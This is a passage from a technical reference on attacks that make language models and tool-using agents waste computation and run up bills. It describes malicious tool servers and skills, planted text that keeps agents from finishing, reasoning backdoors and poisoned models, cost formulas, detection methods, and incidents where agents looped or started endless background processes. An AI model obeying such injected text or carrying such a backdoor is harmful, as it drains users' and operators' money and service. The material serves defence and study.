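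| Questions | No trigger | Weaker trigger | Stronger trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-Flan | 79.6%, 72 tokens | 79.2%, 202 tokens | 80.0%, 276 tokens |
| GSM8K | 78.8%, 149 tokens | 80.0%, 319 tokens | 82.0%, 429 tokens |
| Math-500 | 42.8%, 253 tokens | 68.8%, 735 tokens | 69.0%, 882 tokens |

On CoT-Flan, the stronger trigger almost quadrupled the output without meaningfully changing accuracy, so the added tokens were wasted. They were also wasted on GSM8K for four of the five models, whose accuracy changed by between −1 and +2 points. QwQ-32B, for example, went from 87% with 162 tokens to 88% with 424. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-7B, which started with the lowest accuracy and gained 14 points.

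On Math-500, the weaker trigger added 483 tokens and raised accuracy by 26 points, or about 1,900 extra tokens per additional correct answer. At $10 per million output tokens, each additional correct answer costs about two cents, which most people with a difficult problem would consider worth paying. The stronger trigger added another 147 tokens but barely raised accuracy further. Those extra tokens were wasteful because the models had already regained as much accuracy as these checks could give them.

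An attacker who only wants to waste computation would therefore do better with a model that already reasons well, since extra checks would improve its answers less. BadReasoner doesn't show how the attack would work on such a model, because the fine-tuning weakened the models on hard problems. To find out, researchers could fine-tune on full-length reasoning, confirm that the clean version matches the released model's accuracy, and then measure what the trigger adds.

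Failing the test doesn't show that a model was attacked, because untampered models fail it too. Wu and colleagues trained a 7B model for brevity, and it was slightly more accurate on MATH-500 than the released version while using a quarter of the tokens. The additional training may have improved its mathematics a little, but most of the released model's reasoning on these problems still appears to have been unnecessary. This fourfold difference, which involved no attacker, is larger than the 3.2-fold increase from Yi and colleagues' backdoor on the same benchmark.

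## How waste multiplies when a model works in a loop with tools

An agent rereads its entire input, which grows each time, at every step, whereas a model that answers a question in a single step reads its input only once.

Suppose someone asks an agent why a program keeps crashing. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's question. The model replies with a tool call, to open the error log, for example. The software runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the history, and sends the whole history back, because the model retains nothing between prompts. The model processes the whole history and generates another tool call, this time to open a source file, and the cycle repeats.

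The loop usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool. In the coding agent that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, it can also end when the model calls a special completion tool, fails three times in a row to recover from an error, or reaches a step limit. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent frameworks, whose limits are 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps. Until the loop reaches such a limit, the model decides when the task is finished, based on text that includes the tools' output.

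### How the reading adds up

A formula in the work of Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, gives the total. If the first prompt has P tokens and every tool result adds T, the first call reads P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and so on. Over N calls, the number of tokens the model reads is:

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The second term has the same form as the number of comparisons in a hash table whose items all collide, because in both cases each step goes back over everything before it. The formula leaves out the model's own replies, which are usually added to the history too, so real totals tend to be higher.

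The table uses a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and tool results of 1,000 tokens each.

| Model calls | Tokens read | Of these, new | Of these, read before | Price in full-price tokens, if repeats cost a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | 11,000 | 54,000 | 16,400 |
| 20 | 230,000 | 21,000 | 209,000 | 41,900 |
| 40 | 860,000 | 41,000 | 819,000 | 122,900 |

Going from 20 calls to 40 multiplies the amount the model reads by 3.7. The amount grows the same way in ordinary tasks, where no one is attacking the model. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) attributes most of the extra input in ordinary tool use to resending the instructions, tool descriptions and history, and warns that failed calls can cause runaway growth.

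Caching reduces the repeated processing. The server keeps the KV cache for the history it has already processed, and when the next prompt begins with the same text, it processes only the new part. At best, the server newly processes P + (N − 1)T tokens in total, which grows linearly with the number of calls. But providers that discount cached tokens still charge for them, so the discount shrinks the second term of the formula without removing it. In the last column of the table, the price still almost triples between 20 and 40 calls. The cached history also takes up memory, and the model still compares every new token with all of it.

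The growth in input tokens affects the bill and the server's memory much more than the electricity use. At the GPT-5.4 prices quoted earlier, an output token costs six times as much as an input token, so reading 860,000 tokens without caching costs as much as writing about 143,000. Based on Ruf and Detyniecki's energy measurements, the same reading would use only as much energy as writing about a thousand tokens, or a few thousand on less efficient software.

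Limiting the length of each response does not stop this growth, because the limit applies only to what the model writes in one call. In the example, the model could keep every reply under 100 tokens and still read 860,000. The limit also resets with each call, so a model that may write M tokens per response can write up to N × M tokens over N calls.

### Malicious tools

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the model chooses tools by reading free-text descriptions that the protocol does not check. Whoever runs a tool can influence the agent through the tool's description and the results it returns, without changing the model or the agent's code.

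In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the text that a tool server shows the agent. The altered server led the agent through a series of unnecessary calls, each with a long output, before returning the correct result. The agent therefore usually completed the task.

The abstract's figure of up to 658 times the cost per query compares output tokens, not money. It comes from Mistral Large on BFCL, a set of tool-use tasks, where the model averaged 87 output tokens per query with the honest server and 57,255 with the malicious one. That 57,255 was the shortest average output under attack across six models and two sets of tasks, but it produced the largest factor because its honest baseline was also the shortest. The longest average, 90,298 tokens from Seed-32B, was only 95 times its baseline. Each response was limited to 16,384 tokens, so even the shortest average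 under attack equaled more than three full responses.

For Llama 3.3 70B on the other set of tasks, output tokens rose 315-fold and energy use rose 561-fold, from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. Throughput for ordinary requests on the same machine fell from 3,594 to 1,672 tokens per second. OverThink, which lengthens a single response, hardly slowed these requests in the same test. The researchers used a simulated agent with prepared tool results.

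A loop can also arise from several tools that each do something trivial. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, added 14 such tools to an agent's normal set, and these sent the agent from one to another and eventually back to the start. In a general-purpose agent with 100 normal tools, the added tools multiplied total input and output tokens by up to 14.6. In Qwen-Code, a coding agent, the largest average increase was 142-fold, from 45,900 tokens per problem to 6.5 million, with MiniMax-M2 as the model.

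Averaged over seven programming problems, MiniMax-M2 took 27.5 times as long. GLM-4.6 used 101 times the tokens but took only 10 times as long, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used 5.5 times the tokens and took 7.1 times as long. The agents could take up to 1,000 turns, far more than the framework limits mentioned above. Some runs used up their budgets without producing an answer. The general-purpose agents mostly stayed accurate on science questions, but three models solved fewer than 10% of a set of programming tasks, which a user would soon notice.

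Lee and colleagues also tried suppressing the words that reasoning models tend to use to begin another round of thought. Token use still rose by up to 15 times, because the waste came from extra calls and not from long reasoning within each call.

### The same idea in a working assistant

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack much like the one in *Beyond Max Tokens* on a real agent, the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions and code. The researchers wrote a malicious skill and paid for the model calls themselves. According to Zhang and colleagues, the first version of the paper reported a six- to seven-fold increase in tokens. The revised version covers three models and reports 2.7 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as a comparable normal request.

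Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest increase, from 13,337 input tokens to 218,697, while its output rose by only about 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash's input almost tripled, even though it wrote a script to produce the tedious text that the skill required. Claude Sonnet 4.6's input rose to five times its normal level at the most demanding setting, and the model failed to return the expected result.

None of the three wrote more than about 5,300 tokens, while the models in the simulated agent averaged at least 57,000. Part of the gap is probably because an agent with a command line can take shortcuts that a simulator doesn't offer. The models and attack settings also differed.

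Most of the extra input came from the cache. For Claude, cached input rose from about 51,000 tokens to 295,000, while uncached input rose only from 9,000 to 15,000. Dong and colleagues priced every input token at the full rate, and they call the resulting costs upper bounds. If cached tokens were priced at a tenth of that rate, the cost of Claude's input would rise 3.1-fold instead of 5.1-fold.

### A factor of 14,293

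The largest factor comes from DoW-Bench, the test system Zhang and colleagues built for *Persistent Billable State*. The attacker controls a tool that the agent is already allowed to use. In most of the attacks, the tool returns plausible results padded with useless text and prompts the agent to make another call. The padding stays in the agent's history, so the victim pays for it again at every later step.

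The researchers ran 243 sessions on six families of models. For each session, they calculated an input amplification factor:

input tokens in all calls / input tokens in the first call

The highest factor was 14,293. But the baseline is the first call of the same session rather than a normal session, so long sessions score highly even when nothing is wrong. In the worked example, a normal session of 20 calls has a factor of 115, and one of 40 calls has a factor of 430.

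A short starting prompt raises the factor further. If the prompt in the example had 100 tokens instead of 2,000, a session of 20 calls would read 192,000 tokens instead of 230,000, but its factor would be 1,920. The DoW-Bench sessions began with requests of two to ten tokens, and their first prompts seem to have been very short. On Llama 3.3 70B, one attack had an average factor of 22.6 even though no run lasted more than two turns. By the formula, a single tool result must have been about 20 times as long as the starting prompt.

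The number of turns strongly affected how much the attacks wasted. Attacks multiplied resource use by a factor about four times as large in the more affected model families as in the less affected ones. When the researchers cut 44 recorded attacks off after two to four turns, the factor was only 1.5 times as large. Repeated runs also varied widely. For one attack on Llama 3.3 70B, the standard deviation was three times the average, so the maximum is a poor guide to a typical session.

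In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with the full history, with earlier results deleted, and with short summaries in their place. Keeping everything made sessions 21–36% more expensive than deleting or summarising, after allowing for cached prices. For an operator, this is a more useful measure of what useless text costs than the factor of 14,293, because it compares sessions on the same tasks and measures money. But simply deleting old results is a poor way to save that money. When a task depended on earlier results, agents without them succeeded in only two of 12 attempts with each of two providers.

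### Keeping an agent from finishing

Because the model decides when to stop, an attacker can target that decision. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent would treat its task as incomplete. The attack needs no access to the model's weights. The researchers tested eight models on 60 tasks with simulated tools. Fixed texts made the agents take, on average, 2.33 times as many steps as they did without the attack. Texts tailored to the agent and the task raised the average to 3.57 times, with a maximum of 25. The attack was less effective on mathematics problems than on open-ended research, where an agent has no clear sign that it has done enough.

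Total token use rose 3.93-fold, only slightly more than the number of steps. If rereading had accounted for most of the tokens, they would have grown much faster than steps. Short results from the simulated tools would explain why they didn't. The tailored texts came from repeated trials on each agent and task, so a real attacker would need a similar agent to practise on.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who is a customer of a subscription service. The customer supplies a tool that reports the status of a background process and asks the agent to confirm that the process has finished. The reports are true, but continuing activity prevents the process from finishing, so the agent keeps checking after it has completed the real task. The customer pays a flat fee, and the provider pays for the extra calls.

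The attack needs both the tool and the altered request. In one test, the agent made four calls with the tool and the original request, and seven with the altered request but no tool. With both, it made 40 calls in a test that allowed 40 turns. When the background process had already finished, it made only five.

The largest increase in this study was 94-fold, in requests to the simulated apps of the AppWorld benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 made a median of 29 requests normally and about 2,700 under attack. Token use rose less, by a median of 8.7 times over matched runs. In several tests, the limit set on the run largely determined the size of the increase. On one office task with a limit of 200 rounds, Qwen3.8-27B went from five tool calls to 200.

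Yu and colleagues also ran LoopTrap against two of the same models on two tasks, with a limit of 40 turns. LoopTrap multiplied tool calls by 2.5 to 10, compared with 7 to 10 for OverServe. On one task, where a run without an attack took four calls, both attacks reached 40, so the test could not show which was stronger. Direct comparisons like this are rare, but this one was not independent, because Yu and colleagues created OverServe.

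Other attackers use the victim's computing resources for their own work rather than just wasting them. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes third-party tools that exploit an agent's trust to make it do unauthorised work for the attacker.

An agent's own software can also have flaws that can be used to exhaust resources. AgentDoS, a system that Luo, Dai and colleagues presented in 2026, searches for them by testing agents with automatically generated inputs. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, it found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. This suggests that the flaws are common, but the counts don't measure how much computation each one could waste.

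Agents can also get stuck when nobody is attacking them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that had access to email, chat and files and fell into conversational loops. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending.

### Why the factors don't form a ranking

The same attack can have very different factors, depending on what is counted and what it is compared with. Suppose an agent needs five calls for a task, and an attack raises this to 40. The prompt and tool results have the same lengths as in the earlier example, and each reply has 100 tokens. The number of calls and the number of output tokens both rise eightfold, but input tokens rise 43-fold, from 20,000 to 860,000. The attacked session uses 430 times as many input tokens as its first call, but even the unattacked session uses 10 times as many as its first call.

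The published factors differ in the same ways.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Resource | Baseline | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Output tokens per query | Same queries with the honest server | 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 added tools | Input and output tokens | Same agent without the added tools | 142 |
| Dong and colleagues | An installed skill | Input tokens | A comparable normal request | 16.4 |
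| Zhang and colleagues, DoW-Bench | A tool's results | Input tokens | First call of the same session | 14,293 |
| Xu and colleagues | Text that the agent reads | Steps | Same tasks without the attack | 25 |
| Yu and colleagues | A tool and the request | Requests to apps | Same task without the attack | 94 |

Some of these figures are averages and others are single extremes. The 658 is an average over a set of queries, the 142 is an average over seven problems, and the 14,293 comes from one session. Lee and colleagues' highest result for a single problem is 971, almost seven times their average of 142. The tests also set different limits on calls, and an attack that runs until something stops it will look stronger under a higher limit.

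### What a poisoned model would add

These attacks work through tools, requests or other content and leave the model's weights unchanged. The experiments therefore show that models nobody has tampered with can waste a lot of computation in a loop, but they don't test models trained to waste it.

There is less evidence on trained models. Gao and colleagues poisoned agents so that they reliably got stuck, but did not count the tokens the agents used. SlowBA, the backdoor for agents that operate a computer through its screen, made each response longer. Neither study measured how input grows over a long session.

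A poisoned model could waste computation even when its tools and documents have not been tampered with. The backdoors described earlier do this in single responses. The same could happen across a long task with many tool calls, but this is an inference.

Suppose a model had learned to check every tool result with a second, unnecessary call. A task that needs 20 calls would then take 40. If each check returned as much text as the original call, then by the growth law the model would read 860,000 tokens instead of 230,000. Longer replies would also add to the total wherever the software keeps them in the history. The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the extra calls, but this example assumes that training can reliably produce them.

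The poisoned agents that got stuck and the redundant checks that BadReasoner added within a response both suggest that training can make a model more likely to keep going. Models that haven't been poisoned also differ in how easily they keep going. With the fixed texts from Xu and colleagues, GLM-5 took only 1.3 times as many steps as normal, while GPT-4o mini took 3.5 times as many. Differences in training may well explain some of that gap.

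But a habit that lasts for a few checks in one response may not last through dozens of steps when uncompromised tools keep returning evidence that the task is done. The extra calls could also interfere with the work, as they did in Lee and colleagues' programming tests. None of the studies discussed here both trained an agent to make unnecessary calls while still completing its tasks and counted tokens over whole sessions.

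## What the waste costs and who pays

In the earlier example, an agent that makes 40 calls instead of 20 reads an extra 630,000 tokens. Depending on the contracts, the user, the company that runs the agent or the provider of the model may pay for them.

Researchers studied attacks that run up a victim's bill long before they studied them in language models. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites a 2008 post by Hoff about "economic denial of sustainability" in cloud computing.

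### From serverless functions to language models

In serverless computing, a developer uploads small programs, called functions, to a cloud company. The company runs a function whenever a request arrives and charges for its running time. If requests surge, the company automatically runs more copies of the function. A flood of requests that would knock an ordinary server offline may therefore leave a serverless application working but greatly increase the developer's bill.

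*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defines the attack as deliberately triggering functions, continually and in large numbers, until the bills use up the victim's money. An attacker can raise the bill by sending more requests or by making each one run longer. To test the second method, the researchers uploaded images of different sizes to a function that makes thumbnails. An image 540 pixels wide took 0.24 seconds, and one 8,640 pixels wide took 9.9 seconds, 41 times as long.

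Kelly and colleagues used the cloud companies' price lists to estimate what sending more requests would cost the victim. If 1,000 machines each sent 2,000 requests an hour, the victim would owe roughly $40,000 after a month. Each machine would send requests too slowly to look like a flood. At the time, the researchers knew of no publicly recorded attack.

That $40,000 pays for about 1.4 billion requests, at less than three thousandths of a cent each. Language models cost far more per request, so an attacker needs much less traffic to run up the same bill. At $0.002 per request, it would take 20 million requests.

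In the serverless attack, the attacker has to trigger every function, but in the DoW-Bench attacks by Zhang and colleagues, the victim's own agent makes the costly calls. The attacker in these attacks needs neither the victim's password nor a network of machines.

### How the contract moves the loss

Under metered pricing, the customer who calls the model pays for every token, even if that customer is a company whose own users pay a fixed fee or nothing.

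Under a flat subscription, the provider collects the same fee however much the model writes, so extra computation reduces its profit. In OverServe, an attack by Yu and colleagues, a subscriber exploits this arrangement by keeping an agent checking on a background process. If the subscription has a usage allowance, somebody else's attack can also use it up, and the subscriber then loses access rather than money.

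An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware pays for the electricity and machines. A few wasteful requests cost it little when the server is quiet, but when the server is busy they take capacity from other users. The malicious tool that Zhou and colleagues tested cut throughput for ordinary requests by more than half, so an operator would need slightly more than twice as many machines to restore it.

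A spending limit changes the kind of loss as well as its size. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack can use up an agent's budget before the task is finished, while an agent without a budget keeps spending. Kelly and colleagues had made the same point about serverless functions, where a cap on requests can turn denial of wallet back into denial of service.

### The price of a session

A session is everything an agent does for one task, and it may include many calls to the model. Zhang and colleagues calculate its price by adding up the calls:

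session cost = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

GPT-5.4 costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, if the agent from the earlier example writes 100-token replies, a session of 20 calls costs about 58 cents for 230,000 input tokens and 3 cents for 2,000 output tokens. With 40 calls, the input costs $2.15 and the output 6 cents. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 40-call session costs about 37 cents in total instead of $2.21.

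In DoW-Bench, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal one. Of the 69 attacked sessions with a price, 51 cost more than $0.10, the point at which one version of the researchers' defence would stop a session. The table shows three of the six kinds of attack and the totals for all six.

| Sessions | Number priced | Average | Median | Highest | Above $0.10 |
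|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 | $0.014 | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 |
| Large tool results from the start | 16 | $1.43 | $1.29 | $3.40 | 14 |
| Small results at first, larger ones later | 19 | $0.53 | $0.58 | $0.72 | 17 |
| Results sized to stay under suspected limits | 14 | $0.34 | $0.08 | $1.37 | 5 |
| All attacks | 69 | $0.82 | $0.72 | $3.40 | 51 |

Based on the averages, attacked sessions seem to have cost about 59 times as much as normal ones, far less than the 14,293-fold increase in input tokens that the same study reports. The attacks designed most carefully to avoid notice tended to cost the victim less.

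The researchers calculated these prices from list prices and the token counts that providers reported, charging the full rate for all input, including cached tokens. They could price only 69 of the 221 attacked sessions and nine of the 35 normal ones, because the rest ran on services with no listed charge. With so few normal sessions, the factor of 59 is a rough guide.

Each attacked session costs little, so the damage depends on how many sessions the attacker can reach. At the average of $0.82 per session, an attacker would need about 49,000 sessions to run up the $40,000 that Kelly and colleagues estimated. A malicious tool with a handful of users would never reach that many, but a popular one might.

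### A simple damage estimate

Many of the other attacks affect single requests, and only some of those requests. A simple formula gives the extra cost:

extra cost = requests × share affected × (cost multiplier − 1) × normal cost per request

The formula subtracts one from the multiplier because the victim would have paid the normal cost anyway. The next table applies it to a service that handles a million requests at a normal cost of $0.002 each, or $2,000 in total. All the inputs are illustrative.

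| Attack | Share affected | Cost multiplier | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger, large effect | 1% | 30 | $580 |
| Every request, small effect | 100% | 1.5 | $1,000 |
| Common phrase as the trigger, moderate effect | 30% | 6 | $3,000 |

The attack with the largest multiplier does the least damage here. Its rare trigger would have to appear in about 1.7% of requests to match the constant multiplier of 1.5. The third row resembles the backdoor by Li, Yang and colleagues that honest users set off when they ask for a short summary. It can affect a large share of traffic without further work by the attacker.

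The multiplier in the formula is the increase in cost, which is usually smaller than the increase in output. At the GPT-5.4 prices, a request with 200 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs $0.002. If an attack makes the output 30 times as long, the request costs $0.0455, or about 23 times as much, because the input still costs the same. The gap between an attack's effect and the increase in cost may be much wider for image classifiers, because sponge poisoning mainly raises energy use, and electricity is only part of what a request costs.

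The multiplier and the normal cost also have to come from the same kind of request. In the first row, the attack adds 5.8 cents to each affected request. If a reasoning model normally costs $0.02 per request and the attack adds the same 5.8 cents, the multiplier is only 3.9, but the total damage is still $580. Combining the reasoning model's normal cost with the factor of 30 from a paper with short baseline answers would give $5,800, ten times too much.

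The formula leaves out delay and lost service, which can cost more than the tokens. If customers give up because a service is slow, the operator loses their business as well as the computing time. Staff also have to find the cause, and the company may buy hardware it wouldn't otherwise need. A hospital or a trading firm could suffer serious harm from a short interruption that adds almost nothing to its computing bill.

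### What the attacker spends

When an attacker pays the normal price for tokens, the provider may profit from the attack, since the tokens presumably cost it less than that to produce. That profit could disappear if the extra load drives other customers away.

An attacker with a subscription pays a flat fee. If the fee is $20 a month and each attacked session costs the provider 80 cents more than a normal one, the provider's extra cost equals the fee after 25 sessions in a month. The $20 is illustrative, and the 80 cents is based on list prices in DoW-Bench. The provider's own costs are probably lower than list prices, so the real number of sessions is probably higher.

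A malicious tool or a poisoned model can cost the attacker almost nothing per use. Gao and colleagues spent less than a dollar to poison GPT-4o. But the attacker also has to get other people to install the tool or deploy the model, and the published costs don't include that work.

A backdoor with a rare trigger adds another expense, because someone has to send the trigger. The attack in the first row of the table takes 10,000 requests. If the service charges the attacker more than 5.8 cents per request, the attacker spends more than the victim loses.

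### Why anyone would do it

Kelly and colleagues describe a company that tries to hold back a rival start-up by sending it a slowly growing stream of fake requests. The start-up pays the higher bills and, because the traffic looks like success, may also borrow money or expand to serve users who don't exist. The company then stops the requests. The researchers suggest that politically motivated attackers could use the same method to drain an opponent's funds.

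This scenario applies well to a free chatbot, where fake users look like growth. A wasteful model instead raises the cost of serving real users without adding new ones. That could still hurt a rival with thin margins, but it would look like poor efficiency and wouldn't tempt the company to expand.

Extortion is a common motive for denial-of-service attacks, but it seems less suited to denial of wallet. Kelly and colleagues compare denial of wallet to espionage or sabotage, because it does the most harm when the victim doesn't notice it. A blackmailer has to reveal the attack to demand payment, and the victim can then block the traffic, remove the tool or replace the model. A company that can't tolerate an interruption might still pay.

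An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service has less need for secrecy. If the operator has a strict budget, running up costs may be the easiest way to shut the service down. If the operator has no such budget, the attacker can try to overload its servers instead.

### Sellers who charge by the token

A dishonest seller who charges by the token can profit directly from making a model wordy, because the customer pays for the extra tokens. The seller could also report more tokens than the model wrote, which inflates the bill without wasting any computation. A customer who can't see the reasoning tokens may be unable to detect either practice.

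Software that tracks spending usually has to trust the provider's count of usage. For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) built a program that sets aside money before each call and refuses calls that might exceed the budget. The program can guarantee that spending stays within budget only if the provider reports usage truthfully, an assumption that Khan notes other spending trackers also make. It also needs an upper bound on the output. Khan doesn't consider the caller's output limit a reliable bound for reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit may not cover. First estimates of how much money to set aside for this reasoning have been wrong by a factor of about ten.

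None of this is evidence that a provider has inflated its bills. Many providers also have a reason not to train a model to be wordy, because they sell the same model through flat-rate subscriptions, where they pay for the extra output themselves. A provider could avoid that cost by adding a hidden instruction of the kind Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested only to requests from customers who pay by usage.

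### Accidental losses

The best-documented losses are accidents. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for reports of overspending between 2023 and 2026, and confirmed 63 incidents. Another 47 entries mostly describe missing budget controls or ask for new ones. A second person independently classified the entries and agreed with the first classification on 89% of them.

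The largest single loss was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which got stuck in a loop while compacting its history. Many reports give no dollar amount. The most common problem across all entries was a retry loop, in which the software repeats a failed step with no limit on total cost. In one project, a component that monitored the agent could read up to 2 million tokens in one call. At $2.50 per million tokens, that call would cost $5, more than the most expensive session in DoW-Bench.

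Developers often fixed the faults within a day or two of a report. Khan found no case in which someone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but a collection of reported overruns would miss those cases. Khan searched for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. It also covers only public projects, and large companies may have bigger losses that they don't report publicly.

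A September 2026 report by Mandiant, Google's security firm, describes a much larger loss that involved no attacker. A financial company had given an agent the job of correcting errors in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted entry, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record, making more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour and running up a $50,000 cloud bill. It also disrupted live business transactions, and the $50,000 doesn't include the cost of that disruption. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the report for the security press, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarises the case.

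The bill comes to about $3.30 per call, roughly as much as the most expensive whole session in DoW-Bench. At $2.50 per million tokens, each call would have had to read about 1.3 million tokens. The agent also made more than four calls per second, which is very fast for a model that reads that much and waits for a result each time. So either it ran many calls in parallel on an expensive model, or much of the money went on other paid cloud services. Churchill mentions "high-cost API calls" but doesn't break down the bill. The case shows how quickly an agent can spend money, but it doesn't measure wasted tokens.

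### Stolen access

Criminals also run up large bills with stolen passwords and API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to a service. Security companies call this LLMjacking when the service is a language model. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026), Google says these attacks have generated more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges.

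Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an attack on Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia. The attacker used a key that Davies had left in a published project to send more than 60,000 requests overnight. The bill was about $18,400, or about 30 cents per request. It exceeded both the budget of about $7 that Davies had set and a spending cap of $1,400.

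Stolen keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, led to a $14,000 loss (InfoQ, 2026). On Amazon's cloud, a call appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost reaches the billing data about a day later. A thief can therefore run up a large bill before the victim sees a charge.

These thefts differ from the other attacks in this reference because the thief wants the model's output, and the victim's bill is a side effect. The model does useful work at its normal cost per request, and the loss comes from the number of requests. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes attackers who set up proxy servers to pool accounts on commercial AI services and share the costs, which suggests that they want cheap access. The tools in LeechHijack are an intermediate case, since they make an agent do the attacker's work without stealing a key.

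A thief with a stolen key can use the model's output or sell the access, but someone who makes a model waste tokens usually gains nothing unless they benefit from the victim's loss. Criminals who want money therefore have good reason to prefer theft, which may limit how many try to poison a model.

None of the losses described here came from a model deliberately trained to waste computation. Khan presents the catalogue as failures of agents and their software, the accounting agent was trying to repair a corrupted record, and the thieves were using models as intended. But a victim could easily mistake waste that a model was trained to produce for one of these accidents, because a retry loop and a backdoor can result in the same number of tokens on a bill.

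## Finding the waste by monitoring cost

A monthly bill adds up the cost of every request, so a backdoor, a retry loop and a busy month can all produce the same total. An operator needs finer measurements to tell them apart. In their survey, Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend assessing resource attacks by looking at the model's behaviour, the hardware load and the effect on the service together. The table lists the main signals.

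| Level | Signal | What it could reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Energy and time per input | Sponge poisoning, on chips that skip zeros | Small increases, which disappear in measurement noise |
| Network | Share of neurons that fire; number of layers run | Sponge poisoning; backdoors that prevent early exits | Longer outputs |
| Response | Output tokens, including reasoning; response time | Overthinking; failure to stop | Extra energy per token |
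| Response | Repetition | Endless loops | Varied, fluent padding |
| Task | Number of model and tool calls; identical calls | Agents kept from finishing | A few calls with huge results |
| Task | Growth of the context between calls | Padded tool results | Long outputs that don't return to the context |
| Task | Total spend | Any attack that costs enough | The cause |

Most attacks affect only some of these signals. An agent that waits for a stuck program writes no tokens, so the problem is visible only in the elapsed time. A padded tool result can add hundreds of thousands of input tokens while the model's output stays short.

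An owner can check for sponge poisoning by counting the neurons that fire, which is easier than measuring energy because it needs no special hardware. Cinà and colleagues found that the attack mostly affects layers that take a maximum, such as ReLU. Counting layer by layer would therefore give a clearer signal than averaging over the whole network.

### Comparing a model with a trusted version

Buyers usually test a new model for accuracy. The same test can reveal waste if they record how much computation each answer uses and run a trusted version of the model on the same questions, with the same hardware, software and output limit. Comparing the two models question by question helps, because a hard question takes more computation on both.

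This kind of test should catch waste that occurs on every input. The sponge-poisoned classifiers described earlier used 23–57% more energy than clean ones, and every test image would add to the evidence. A backdoor is much harder to catch because the test questions probably don't contain the trigger. Without the trigger, the 7B model that Yi and colleagues backdoored averaged 135 tokens on school arithmetic, fewer than the clean version's 150.

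Backdoors sometimes make models write more even without the trigger. On untriggered questions from CoT-Flan, the mixed set of reasoning questions, all five of Yi and colleagues' backdoored models wrote 22% to 74% more than their clean counterparts, though that was only 11 to 37 tokens. To notice this increase, a buyer would need a version of the model fine-tuned on the same examples without the poison, which an attacker has no reason to supply.

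The energy backdoor of Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also affected clean images in some tests. On Tiny ImageNet, the backdoored MobileNetV2 used about 2% more energy on clean images than the untampered network, and the trigger added only another 1%. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored ResNet-18 used slightly less energy on clean images than the untampered network. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) attributes the difficulty of keeping energy use low on clean images partly to the training objective, which has to raise energy use on some images and lower it on others. Comparing a network's energy use on clean images with that of an untampered version may therefore expose a poorly made backdoor without activating it.

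A tester could also hit the trigger by luck. If a fraction f of ordinary requests contains it, the chance that a test of n requests includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 requests has a 9.5% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests. The tester also has to look at the individual answers that use the most computation, since one answer that uses 30 times the normal amount raises the average of 1,000 by only 2.9%. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody writes by accident, even a huge sample of ordinary requests won't contain it.

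### Detectors made for other backdoors

Existing tools that search for unknown triggers mostly look for changes in the model's answers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes methods that probe a model and watch for sudden changes in its label or confidence. Another tool, Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest change to an input that reliably produces a particular wrong answer. A successful backdoor that wastes computation leaves the answer unchanged, so these tools may have no such change to detect.

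The early-exit backdoor of Chen and colleagues might be an exception. It works by lowering the network's confidence at the early exits, so a tool that recorded confidence there could detect the drop.

Detectors for text have similar limits. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes three of them:

- ONION removes parts of the input and checks whether the remaining text becomes more predictable. It could find an odd trigger word whatever the word does to the model, but a trigger written as an ordinary sentence would be harder to spot.
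- BBCaL alters the input step by step and checks whether the model's prediction stays consistent. A cost backdoor need not change the prediction.
- Chain-of-Scrutiny asks the model for its reasoning and checks whether this supports the answer. Reasoning that contains redundant checks still supports the answer.

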